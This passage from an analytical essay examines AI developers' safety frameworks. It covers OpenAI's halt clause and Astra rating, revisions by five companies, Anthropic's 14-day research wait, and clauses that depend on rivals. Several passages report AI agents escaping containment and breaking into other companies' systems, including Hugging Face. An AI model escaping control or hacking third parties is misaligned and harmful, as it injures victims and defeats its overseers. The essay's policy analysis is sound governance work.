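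Even so, OpenAI never halted all development of Astra, which the halt clause seems to require. The company could argue that the clause did not apply before 1 September, because until then it had said only that Astra might be at the Critical level. By the time it confirmed the rating that day, it had put its new safeguards in place and restarted the large run. On this reading, the clause was triggered four days after the longest of the summer's training pauses had ended.

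This order of events can count for or against OpenAI. It stopped some work on preliminary evidence, when it could have continued until it was sure. But it also controlled when the formal rating came, and a developer that can delay the rating until its safeguards are ready will never have to carry out the halt.

Two of the earlier pauses were unrelated to the clause. OpenAI stopped risky runs immediately after the Hugging Face incident, and the models involved were not rated Critical. It would probably have ordered those pauses without any framework. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a looser reason for acting, writing that the company had always said it would do so "if we felt that model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment" (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). Outsiders cannot check whether that condition has been met, because it depends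 on what the company feels.

### Who set the terms for restarting

OpenAI itself wrote the conditions for restarting its training, after the pauses had begun. In 2025 it had expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level. It was still rewriting the framework on 18 August 2026, as its models were reaching the thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, it rated Astra using the April 2025 definition.

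The September statement outlines the Critical standard for cybersecurity. Safeguards must robustly prevent malicious users from using the model for advanced attacks, and must rapidly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. OpenAI published test results with this outline but did not say which results would have been too poor, so nobody outside the company can tell whether a refusal rate of 80%, instead of 91.5%, would have delayed the release.

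A developer in this position has an incentive to choose a lenient standard. Suppose it could meet a lenient standard in three weeks and a strict one in 26, so the lenient standard would shorten the halt by 23 weeks. If critics would notice that the standard was weak, and the developer considered their reaction as bad as five more weeks of halt, it would still choose the lenient standard. It would choose the strict one only if it considered the reaction worse than 23 more weeks. Setting the standard before anybody knows how long it will take to meet removes much of this incentive.

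OpenAI did not necessarily choose a lenient standard. Its new controls were expensive, and it kept some smaller experimental runs on hold after restarting the large one. The company may also have needed the Hugging Face incident to learn which controls mattered, since a standard written in 2023 would have left out some of them.

The escape of 20 September is evidence that the new controls were not strict enough. It came 23 days after OpenAI restarted the large run on the grounds that its new safety and security requirements were in place. The model may not have come from that run, but it escaped from an environment that OpenAI had meant to be secure.

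At the start of its second pause, OpenAI announced the conditions for resuming. These were still general, and OpenAI still judged for itself whether it had met them. On 28 September OpenAI went further, arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally this would amount to a safety case, a detailed, evidence-based argument that a system's risks are acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

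If OpenAI adopts such a rule, it will have to give a written argument for continuing a run, even without an incident or a Critical rating. Somebody could later compare that argument with what happened. The rule would bind the company more tightly if OpenAI had to publish the argument or get somebody else to accept it.

### Did the framework bind OpenAI?

There is a good case that OpenAI did bind itself. It wrote the rule long before it had a model the rule applied to. When Astra approached the threshold, the company disclosed this at once, paused work on its most advanced model and held back its largest planned RL run. It said meeting the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

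OpenAI also acted without waiting for its main rival, Anthropic. On 14 August Anthropic had said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. It paused some of its training only around the beginning of September, after OpenAI had restarted the large run (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). OpenAI did not invoke the framework's clause on competitors in its statements that summer.

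The opposing case is that OpenAI paused briefly and resumed when it was ready. The pause was "narrower than the word implies", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*. Smaller training runs continued throughout. OpenAI defined the safeguards, tested them and decided they were sufficient, and no outsider had the power to keep the run on hold. OpenAI released the model days after giving it the highest risk rating in the framework.

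OpenAI also had strong reasons to stop. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its models had just broken into other companies' systems, an incident that later led to a Senate investigation. Another escape could have harmed OpenAI as well as the victims, and the framework lists the company's infrastructure among the possible targets of a Critical model. The August pauses are therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if the danger were less visible or fell mostly on other people.

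The framework seems to have influenced how OpenAI treated Astra. It gave staff a threshold to test for and required the company to act on a possible Critical rating. Without it, OpenAI might have tightened security after the hack but treated Astra's test results as a selling point. This influence still falls short of commitment in the economists' sense, because the framework never clearly made OpenAI stop for longer than it wanted to.

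Only a longer halt could show whether OpenAI was willing to stop for a year or just for a month, since a developer of either kind would have behaved as OpenAI did in August. If the new safeguards had failed their tests in late August, with Astra nearly ready for sale and rivals still training, OpenAI would have had to choose between a delay of unknown length and a weaker standard. Its framework would have let the same leadership make that choice.

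## How often developers have revised their safety frameworks

OpenAI's leaders could have rewritten their halt clause at any point in the summer of 2026, and other developers are also free to rewrite theirs. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI revised their frameworks at least 17 times between September 2023 and December 2026. Some of the revisions were unrelated to stopping, but others changed when the company would have to stop or what it would have to do before restarting.

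### Seventeen revisions by five companies

The table lists the versions known by early December 2026. "Mixed" means a revision strengthened the halt clause in one respect and weakened it in another. OpenAI called its first framework a beta and xAI called its first a draft, but the table includes both because the companies published them as guides to their conduct.

| Developer and version | Date | Effect on the halt clause |
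|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version |
| Anthropic 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Mixed: new threshold for AI research, but a wider exception for careless rivals |
| Anthropic 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Mixed: new weapons threshold, but no more deadline for defining the next level's tests |
| Anthropic 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Loosened: easier security standard |
| Anthropic 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Removed: no more unilateral promise to pause |
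| Anthropic 3.1, 3.2, 3.3 and 3.4 | 2 April, 29 April, 26 May and 8 July 2026 | Left alone |
| OpenAI 1 (beta) | December 2023 | First version |
| OpenAI 2 | April 2025 | Mixed: safeguards no longer prevent a halt from starting, but writing a standard may end it |
| Google DeepMind 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | First version |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | Unclear |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | Mixed: new threshold for manipulation, but a vaguer one for AI research |
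| Google DeepMind 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | Mixed: higher security, but some safeguards not needed for further development |
| Meta 1.0 | February 2025 | First version |
| Meta 1.1 | Between February 2025 and April 2026 | Unclear |
| Meta 2 | 8 April 2026 | Unclear: more risks covered, rule for stopping reworded |
| xAI draft | February 2025 | First version |
| xAI, first final version | 20 August 2025 | Loosened: no more capability thresholds |
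| xAI, second version | 30 December 2025 | Left alone |
| xAI, third version | 30 June 2026 | Mixed: now covers development, but has no numerical limits |

From first version to latest, the average gap between versions was 4.2 months at Anthropic, about five and a half at xAI, seven at Meta, nearly eight at Google DeepMind and 16 at OpenAI. Across the five companies, that averages one revision per company every six months, or every nine months if the period is extended to December 2026.

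Anthropic revised its safety framework eight times in 34 months, often in quick succession. The first version stood for almost 13 months, according to the dates in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), but five of the eight revisions, including version 3.4, came within 45 days of the one before.

At that rate, a promise is unlikely to stay the same throughout a long project. At least one new version of Anthropic's policy would have appeared during any year-long project that began between mid-October 2023 and early July 2026. If the project began on 1 April 2025, the day after version 2.1 took effect, the security standard would have become easier to meet after six weeks, and the promise to pause would have disappeared five weeks before the end.

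Many of these edits were minor, and only the first four affected the promise to pause. But those four came about seven months apart, so no one could have counted on the promise to stay the same for a year. A government that holds back a law because of such a promise is relying on text that may well change before the end of the project that concerns it.

A developer could reduce this problem by keeping each training run under the version of its framework in force when the run began, unless a later version was stricter. It could still correct its rules for future models, but would gain nothing by loosening them for the current one.

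A developer that rarely revises its framework has not necessarily made a firm promise. OpenAI has revised its framework only once, but the halt clause leaves so much to the judgement of OpenAI's leaders that they have had less need to rewrite it.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind was the third leading developer to publish a framework. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024), if a model reached an evaluation threshold before the right safeguards were ready, the company would pause deployment or development, or adopt further protocols. Because it could choose the protocols instead, the framework never strictly required it to stop.

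By version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, the rule quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* was a test of acceptable risk. The company could continue developing a model that had reached a dangerous level of ability "if, for example," it judged the safeguards and security adequate, so other justifications were also possible.

Version 3.0 also had a vaguer threshold for AI research. In version 2.0, a model reached this threshold if it substantially accelerated AI progress compared with 2020 to 2024, for example by doubling the pace. Version 3.0 replaced those years with "historical rates" and dropped the example. Because the new wording contains no number, Anthropic and METR could not have had their dispute over a factor of 1.97 under it.

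In version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind dropped the words "for example", so the conditions now read like requirements. It recommended stronger security for models that could help with weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation. It also added lower thresholds, called tracked capability levels, at which it will assess and reduce risks that are significant but not yet severe.

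But version 3.1 also makes security against theft and tampering the only condition for continuing to train a model that reaches a threshold for AI research. Google DeepMind can meet that condition by judging its security adequate, for instance because it matches the security of similar models. The company must reduce the risk of misuse or misbehaviour before releasing the model or putting it to high-risk internal use, but not before "further development".

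Google DeepMind counts automating AI research as a high-risk internal use, so an internal body has to accept the remaining risk before staff can use a model that way. A halt on public release would not cover this internal use. The requirement applies to use rather than training, so the company could keep training the model in the meantime.

### Meta

Meta initially promised, in one of the plainest halt clauses, to stop developing any model whose critical risk it could not mitigate. A model reached the critical threshold if it would uniquely enable a scenario that could lead to catastrophe.

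The procedure behind the clause was more flexible, because it allowed Meta to end a halt by revising its framework. If a model seemed to have reached this threshold, Meta would pause development and check whether any other obstacle to the catastrophe remained. If one did, Meta would add new scenarios to its framework and assess the model again.

This can be reasonable, since Meta may not need to stop a model that can't cause the harm in question. But Meta would be looking for those barriers while an expensive model was on hold pending the result.

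Meta announced a "significantly updated and more rigorous" framework in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), along with a safety report on its model Muse Spark. Under the new *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta would develop or deploy a model when it has defined, implemented and validated the safeguards. On its face, this is stricter than OpenAI's halt clause, under which a halt might end once OpenAI had merely specified its standards. The new framework also covers loss of control over AI, which the original did not.

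### xAI

xAI, which develops the Grok models, included thresholds for dangerous capabilities in its draft of February 2025. In July it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of cyberattack ability. In August the company published its final version, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), without those thresholds. xAI had also weakened other commitments. In the draft it would notify law enforcement immediately of an imminent threat, but in the final version it "may" do so.

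The August version set two numerical limits, and xAI kept both in the December version, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025). To be released, a model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It also had to give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, which tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure to lie.

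The second limit was very lax, since xAI could release a model that lied in 49% of the tests. But anybody with the results could check whether the company had kept to it. Neither limit applied to development.

In the next version, the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), xAI promises to proceed with development, release or use only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. The wording is almost identical to a sentence in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The promise covers more of xAI's work than the previous version did, but xAI removed both numerical limits, so outsiders are less able to show that it broke the promise.

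### What twelve frameworks commit developers to

Researchers tried to measure how much twelve safety frameworks commit companies to doing. They adapted 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each framework from 0 to 100% on each criterion. Firm promises scored higher than wording such as "we may consider". The criteria covered four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance. One researcher scored the first three areas and another scored governance, and two more then reviewed all the scores.

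Anthropic scored highest with 34%, and OpenAI scored 33%. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. Anthropic's score was for version 2.2, which still contained the promise to pause.

The researchers also calculated that a company adopting the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54% according to the abstract, or 51% according to the detailed results. Either way, a typical developer could roughly triple its score by copying commitments that other developers had already made.

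These scores are limited because the researchers assessed only what companies had written, not what they did, and deliberately chose a demanding standard. A company could earn credit for defining a threshold even if it was too high to identify a dangerous model in time. Some criteria also required judgement, though the researchers published their reasoning.

Every company scored below 25% for setting risk limits in terms that outsiders could verify. Most also qualified their commitments to pause with vague phrases such as "as appropriate". The researchers concluded that vague commitments make it hard to predict a company's decisions or tell whether it has kept its promises.

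Counts of revisions are also misleading because vague commitments need revising less often. A company that promises to stop "if the risk is unacceptable" may never need to change those words, while one that names a particular test and score will have to revise its framework when the test becomes outdated. The second company would revise its framework more often, but its promise might be more useful.

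### Telling learning from reneging

A developer may revise a rule because it has learned that the rule was wrong or because it no longer wants to obey it, and counting revisions doesn't distinguish the two. The researchers had this problem when Google DeepMind and xAI changed their frameworks during the evaluation without clearly explaining why they had weakened some commitments. They noted that Anthropic, in contrast, gave detailed public reasons for version 3.0 of its framework, although a developer can give good reasons and still be reneging.

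The timing of revisions offers some evidence. If a developer is reneging, its revisions should cluster around the moments when a rule is about to constrain it. All three revisions that the table marks as loosening or removing a halt clause fit this pattern:

- Anthropic eased its security standard at most 17 days before first applying it.
- Anthropic dropped its promise to pause two weeks after stating that it was getting harder to rule out a research threshold.
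- xAI removed its capability thresholds within two months of releasing a model that exceeded some of them.

Any one of these could be a coincidence, especially at a company that revises often. At Anthropic's average rate, a revision has about a one-in-eight chance of falling within any given 17-day period. Three coincidences would be more surprising. As in Anthropic's case, though, honest learning could produce the same pattern.

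None of the 17 revisions clearly tightened a halt clause overall. Three loosened or removed it, six had mixed effects, five left it unchanged, and the effect of the other three is unclear.

The strength of this evidence depends on how often an honest developer would loosen its rules. Suppose a reneging developer loosens the rule in 90% of its clear-cut changes and an honest one in 50%. Three loosenings in a row would be almost six times as likely from a reneging developer as from an honest one. But first drafts may tend to be too strict, so an honest developer might loosen the rule 75% of the time. The same three changes would then be only 1.7 times as likely from a reneging developer, which is weak evidence of reneging.

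A better test of why a developer loosened a rule would be whether the new rule applies to the model that was about to trigger the old one. A developer that relaxes a standard only for models it has not started training gains little in the short term, so it more likely made the change because of something it learned. Anthropic's easier security standard applied immediately, which counts against the company on this test, although it might have met the old standard anyway.

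Legal deadlines are probably a third reason for some revisions. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), all five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, though these "have weak teeth". xAI's December revision, for instance, came two days before a California law on frontier AI took effect, and xAI said the new framework complied with it. A revision like this may be little evidence of whether a company would keep a promise that the law did not require.

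The table supports only tentative conclusions. It covers five companies, and Anthropic made almost half of the revisions and two of the three clear loosenings. Other people might reasonably classify some of the mixed revisions differently. One company's revisions are also not independent of each other, because the same leaders may have made them for the same reasons.

The count may also be incomplete. Anthropic numbers even small changes and publishes marked-up comparisons for many of them, so its high total partly reflects good record-keeping. xAI's June 2026 framework has no change log. A researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI notes in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that the company published version 3.1 without a press release, unlike its earlier versions. It instead added a passage to its almost seven-month-old post announcing version 3.0 (Google DeepMind,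 2025). A company could also change a few words without giving the document a new version number, and outsiders would notice only if somebody had saved the old text.

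## Anthropic's 14-day wait before new models do AI research

The halt clauses that developers keep revising mainly cover training and releasing models, but on 30 November 2026 Anthropic made a promise about AI research. After it finishes training a model that advances the frontier of AI capabilities, it will wait 14 days before using that model for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes these terms from an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

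Few public promises apply to research agents as directly as Anthropic's 14-day wait, but it doesn't stop any agent that is already running. Agents that use older Claude models can keep working during the 14 days, and the new model can join them on day 15.

### What the terms leave open

Amodei wants to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better AI models. In another passage that Häggström quotes, Amodei describes a spectrum. At one end are mundane tasks that AI has done at Anthropic for years, such as writing code to filter data. At the other end, a model would build its successor, and that model the next, without human intervention or understanding. He thinks AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon, and that any company that allowed it would be acting dangerously. A waiting period gives people time to examine each new model before it influences the next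 one.

According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, Anthropic can use the new model for safety and security work straight away. Some projects would be hard to classify. For example, Claude agents have studied how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. This is safety research, but a better way to supervise training might also make the next model more capable.

It is also unclear when the 14 days begin. Pretraining is only the first stage of training, and the promise, read literally, doesn't cover the weeks before training ends, when an unfinished version may already be useful for research. The phrase "advances the frontier" is also ambiguous. It could mean that a model beats Anthropic's own best model, or that it beats every other developer's as well.

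Anthropic adopted the wait "as an experiment". Parekh reports that Amodei used the word to distinguish the company's voluntary steps from permanent commitments. Anthropic could therefore try the wait on one model and then drop it without breaking a promise. Amodei has said the company may also lengthen the wait. The experiment would bind Anthropic more if the company named in advance the results that would lead it to drop or lengthen the wait.

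Amodei suggested that the law he wants Congress to pass should require a wait of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", which a qualified agency could increase substantially. Anthropic's 14-day wait is roughly a sixth to a quarter as long. The legal wait would apply to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so it might apply less often than Anthropic's, which covers every model that advances the frontier.

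### The six-week delay

In the same essay, Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks. News reports differ on what Anthropic delayed. Johnson said it was the release of the company's latest model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, also described a paused release, but reported that Anthropic had pushed back training as well.

The six weeks apply to the pretraining of Anthropic's next generation of models, which the company moved from November to January, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. The pause in releases is a separate measure with its own condition. In a passage that Johnson quotes, Amodei writes that Anthropic "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He adds that the company had limited its own staff's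 use of one frontier model.

| What Anthropic held back | For how long | What ends the hold |
|---|---|---|
| Use of each new frontier model in capabilities research | 14 days after training | The date |
| Pretraining of the next models | At least six weeks, until January | The date, unless Anthropic extends it |
| General release of new frontier models | No fixed period | Better misuse classifiers |
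| Full internal use of one frontier model | No fixed period | More testing and stronger controls |

Anthropic wanted the six-week training delay to protect the next model's weights and improve the model's alignment. Lotz (2026) says in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident, or credible worry about one, prompted the delay. Anthropic will extend it if the company is "not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

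Under this condition, pretraining goes ahead unless someone at Anthropic judges that progress has been too slow. OpenAI's rule for alerts during a run has the opposite default, which is to pause.

Anthropic has also made a change that would take some effort to reverse. Nolan reports that it moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from its RL, pretraining and inference teams, to safety and security work indefinitely, and is moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. With fewer people to build the next model, Anthropic has less to gain from starting early. The company could move them back, but staff and outsiders would probably notice.

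Anthropic's shares rose about 8%, to $98.85, in early trading on 30 November after the announcement, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company had been listed for only 11 days, and its shares had fallen below their offering price of $83 the week before. Weekend rumours that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption, which Nolan notes the company had not confirmed, may have affected the price, so the rise does not show that investors like delays. They might also react very differently to a delay of six months.

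### What 14 days cost

The wait costs Anthropic much less than 14 days of research, because the company keeps working with its older models.

Suppose, for illustration, that a new model would speed up research by 20%. In 14 days without the model, Anthropic would do work that takes about 11.7 days (14 ÷ 1.2) with it. Anthropic therefore loses about 2.3 days of progress by waiting. In general, a wait of W days loses W × (1 − 1/s) days of progress, where s is the pace of research with the new model divided by the pace without it.

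| Speed-up from the new model | Lost in 14 days | Lost in 60 days | Lost in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.3 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 50% | 4.7 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 100% | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |

The last row is probably too high for any single model at present, because several generations of models contributed to the doubling of pace that METR found at Anthropic. But if a model could do kinds of research that its predecessors couldn't do at all, the wait might delay the company's work in that area by almost the full 14 days.

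### Why it is easier to start late than to stop

The 14-day wait comes before the new model has done any of the research being delayed, so it wastes no half-finished experiments, and the developer can still do all the same work two weeks later. A run that has to stop halfway, by contrast, may already have promising results and need little more money to finish.

The wait also ends on a plain date, so nobody has to judge whether it is over.

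Anthropic has less to gain from breaking the rule as the end of the wait approaches. With a 20% speed-up, it would gain 2.3 days of progress by ignoring the wait, 1.2 days by abandoning it after a week, and about four hours by abandoning it on the last day. With an open-ended halt, however, the developer may have as much to gain by breaking it on day 100 as on day one, or more if rivals have caught up by then.

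The six-week delay is also easier to keep than a halt would be, because the pretraining has not begun.

But the new model is a result, and the developer may know how good it is by the time the wait begins. The developer gives up the most by waiting when the model is unusually good at research, which is also when slowing down matters most. Escobar and Zhang's principal faces a similar temptation, but a developer can at least use the 14 days to test the model.

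If Anthropic would have spent two weeks on such tests anyway, it gives up almost nothing by promising to wait. It had already limited internal use of one frontier model while testing continued. For that reason, I think the company will probably keep the promise, but outsiders would learn little from this about whether it would accept a long halt.

### How much time the wait would buy

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has modelled what would happen if a developer kept to the 14-day wait throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research. Lifland (2026) reports the median estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. The wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and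 the second by three and a half to five months.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's latest model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delays are longer than a single wait because the wait applies to every new model. They are still modest because research continues during each wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

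The same group's modelling produced both sets of figures, so their agreement is weak confirmation. Lifland also stresses that the uncertainty is high, and that the estimates for the longer wait generously assume it applies to every small improvement from January 2027.

In the group's model, the six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, even though it sounds like the bigger sacrifice. Lifland thinks that estimate is slightly low. Researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait to start pretraining. Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He may be right that the delay is substantial for Anthropic, which could lose much of a commercial lead, but the public would gain only a few days from it.

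### Is 14 days too little?

Häggström argues that the 14-day wait is hopelessly short. If six more generations of Claude remain before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, six waits would delay that point by only 84 days, even if no progress happens during them. He had compared the slowdown that Amodei (2026) called for in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to braking from 90 km/h to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He now thinks braking to 85 would have been a fairer comparison. He also thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do.

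His calculation includes only the time gained. Two weeks of tests might also reveal that a model is unsafe, and Anthropic could then keep it out of research for much longer. But some problems appear only when models work on long tasks, build up memories or act in large groups, and two weeks may be too short to find them. The wait also begins too late to prevent an escape during training, like the one at OpenAI on 20 September.

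Amodei presents the wait as a small first step. He argues that even a limited delay keeps a new model from immediately working on its successor, The Straits Times reports. The wait also fits his wider "Race to the Top" strategy, in which Anthropic shows that a responsible practice is possible and competition for staff and customers pushes other companies to copy it. Amodei says this works best for the leading company, which gives Anthropic a reason not to adopt a rule that would make it fall behind. He prefers a law that imposes the longer wait on everyone.

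In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to lead the race to the top, which encourages others to join both races. He considers the safety practices at Anthropic's "top" woefully inadequate. He also points out that a company can set an example from second place, as Amodei admits.

This objection matters more for the wait the more each new model speeds up research. If the speedup is 20%, a 60-day wait would set Anthropic back ten days per model, which looks tolerable for a company that has just put off pretraining by six weeks. If it is 100%, waiting 60 days for each of four new models a year would set Anthropic back four months, enough to use up a typical lead. Amodei's case for waiting only 14 days is therefore weaker now than it may be later, when models contribute more to research, though a longer wait would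 also do more good then.

Lifland would also like a longer wait but sees some value in practising with a short one. For example, Anthropic could learn how often staff ask for exceptions and which projects are hard to classify.

### How anyone could check

An outsider would need to know when a model was ready and what it did over the next 14 days. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a post by annawang (2026) on the forum LessWrong, proposes a way to establish the date. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, and the wait would start when the auditor received it. Any further training would change the weights and therefore the hash, so the developer could not start the wait with an early version and then use a better one.

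The proposed rule would cover a family of models as soon as any version was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, so a developer could not avoid the rule by dividing a large advance into many small ones. In an emergency, the auditor could let the developer use one named version early, but only to respond to a particular incident.

A hash can't show what a model has been doing. To find that out, somebody would need the company's usage records, which evaluators working inside Anthropic might be able to see. Even with those records, Anthropic's rule would be hard to check because it depends on the purpose of the research. A log might show that the new model had rewritten a piece of training code, but not whether the aim was to make the next model safer or more capable.

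The rule in annawang's post would forbid all internal use except safety testing. An auditor could check that more easily, since almost any other activity during the wait would be a breach. It would also restrict the developer more, because staff could not use the new model for ordinary work either.

Anthropic could settle some of these details in the framework on the pace of AI development that it plans to publish by 15 January 2027. Amodei writes that the company hopes to formalize its voluntary steps over time. The framework could define when training ends, which research counts and who may grant exceptions. January would be a good time to do this, because the models whose pretraining Anthropic has put off will not be ready for research until later. If the company writes the rule after one of them is finished, it will already know what it would lose with each day of waiting.

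## Promises that depend on what rival developers do

Anthropic adopted its 14-day wait alone, and a company that waits alone has good reason to keep the wait short. A developer can instead make its promise depend on what its rivals do. OpenAI promises strict safeguards but may relax them if a rival is careless. Anthropic promises to delay if its rivals are careful or far behind. These promises differ in who has to prove what, which matters because developers know little about each other's work.

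### OpenAI's right to relax its safeguards

The clause in OpenAI's April 2025 framework applies if another company develops or releases a model at the High or Critical level without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires for the capability in question, such as cyberattacks, but only if it can "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done. It must also meet three conditions:

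- It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI's shorter summary, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), mentions only rivals that release a high-risk system. In practice the clause may apply only to those rivals, because outsiders can test a released model, but OpenAI could rarely confirm much about a rival's unreleased model.

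The clause letting OpenAI loosen its safeguards when a rival is lax makes most sense for misuse. If criminals can already plan a cyberattack with a rival's unprotected model, strict safeguards at OpenAI prevent fewer attacks. But this reasoning doesn't apply to agents that escape. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the damage would have been the same however careless other developers had been. Because the clause covers both dangers, if a rival were lax about misuse, OpenAI could loosen its controls on escapes, and only its own judgement about overall risk would stop it.

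That judgement could also go wrong gradually. Suppose five developers each relax their safeguards, and each raises the chance of a disaster by two percentage points. None of them considers its own increase meaningful, but together they have raised the chance by ten points.

Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. The framework attaches none of the three conditions to this step, so OpenAI might lower its standard after another company's careless release without announcing it.

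### Anthropic's promises to delay

Anthropic makes three promises about its competitors in Appendix A of version 3.4 of its RSP.

| Scenario | Evidence it needs | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
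| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model can make such an argument | To match or exceed these competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
| One competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard significantly improves on Anthropic's own, and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

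A highly capable model is roughly one that meets the policy's AI research threshold. Anthropic announced in November that it had met this threshold, so it may already satisfy half of the condition about being in the lead. The other half requires clear evidence that no rival will soon catch up. Anthropic probably doesn't have that evidence, since Amodei himself thinks the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

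The promise about careful competitors is also hard to trigger, because a single careless company releases Anthropic from it. If three rivals each had an independent 80% chance of having strong safeguards, the chance that all three did would be 51%. With five rivals, it would be 33%. Even if every rival had strong safeguards, Anthropic would still need strong evidence of this, which its rivals might not publish. After OpenAI's models escaped in July and again in September, Anthropic would have struggled to show that autumn that OpenAI had contained the risk.

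Neither promise covers a race in which careless rivals are close behind, which is probably the most dangerous situation. Anthropic's reason for leaving this case out is the one it gave for dropping its unilateral promise, that if it stopped, the careless companies would set the pace of AI development.

Even a clear lead would justify only a limited delay. If Anthropic were four months ahead and its rivals kept working, a delay of about four months would use up the lead, and the promise would lapse. Anthropic would also decide for itself when its lead was no longer significant.

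Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it hasn't promised to, so outsiders can't count on it.

OpenAI can relax its safeguards only after it establishes that a rival has been careless. Anthropic has to delay only if it is convinced that its rivals are careful or far behind. If a rival reveals nothing, OpenAI must therefore keep its safeguards in place, while Anthropic does not have to delay.

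Promises like Anthropic's could also leave every developer waiting for the others. Suppose each one promised to match its competitors once all of them had strong safeguards. The promises would help keep those safeguards in place if every developer already had them, but if none did, each could keep its promise by doing nothing. To get past that point, one developer would have to adopt safeguards first, or all of them would have to do so together.

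### A game with two developers

A simple game shows what it would take for developers to act together. Two developers each choose whether to stop or continue, and the numbers represent how much each values the outcome.

| | Rival stops | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer stops** | 3 for each | 0 for the developer, 4 for the rival |
| **Developer continues** | 4 for the developer, 0 for the rival | 1 for each |

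If neither developer can find out what the other is doing, both will continue. When its rival stops, a developer gets a payoff of 4 by continuing and 3 by stopping. When its rival continues, the developer gets 1 by continuing and 0 by stopping. Continuing is better in both cases, so both developers end up with 1, although each would get 3 if both stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

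Suppose the two developers agree to stop, and each will resume if it catches the other continuing. Let q be the probability that a developer discovers a breach in time to resume. A developer that breaks the agreement gets a payoff of 1 with probability q and 4 otherwise, an average of 4 − 3q. Keeping the agreement gives it 3, so neither developer gains by breaking it if q is at least 1/3.

Trust can't replace a way to detect breaches here. Let p be the probability that the rival is keeping its promise. If breaches are never detected, stopping is worth 3p on average and continuing is worth 1 + 3p. Continuing is therefore better by exactly 1, however much the developer trusts its rival.

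However, detection can largely replace trust. If cheating is detected with probability q, a developer that stops gets 3 against an honest rival and an average of q against a cheating one, because it can resume its run if it detects the cheating. A developer that cheats gets an average of 4 − 3q against an honest rival and 1 against another cheat. Stopping is therefore at least as good as cheating if p, the probability that the rival is honest, is at least (1 − q)/(2q).

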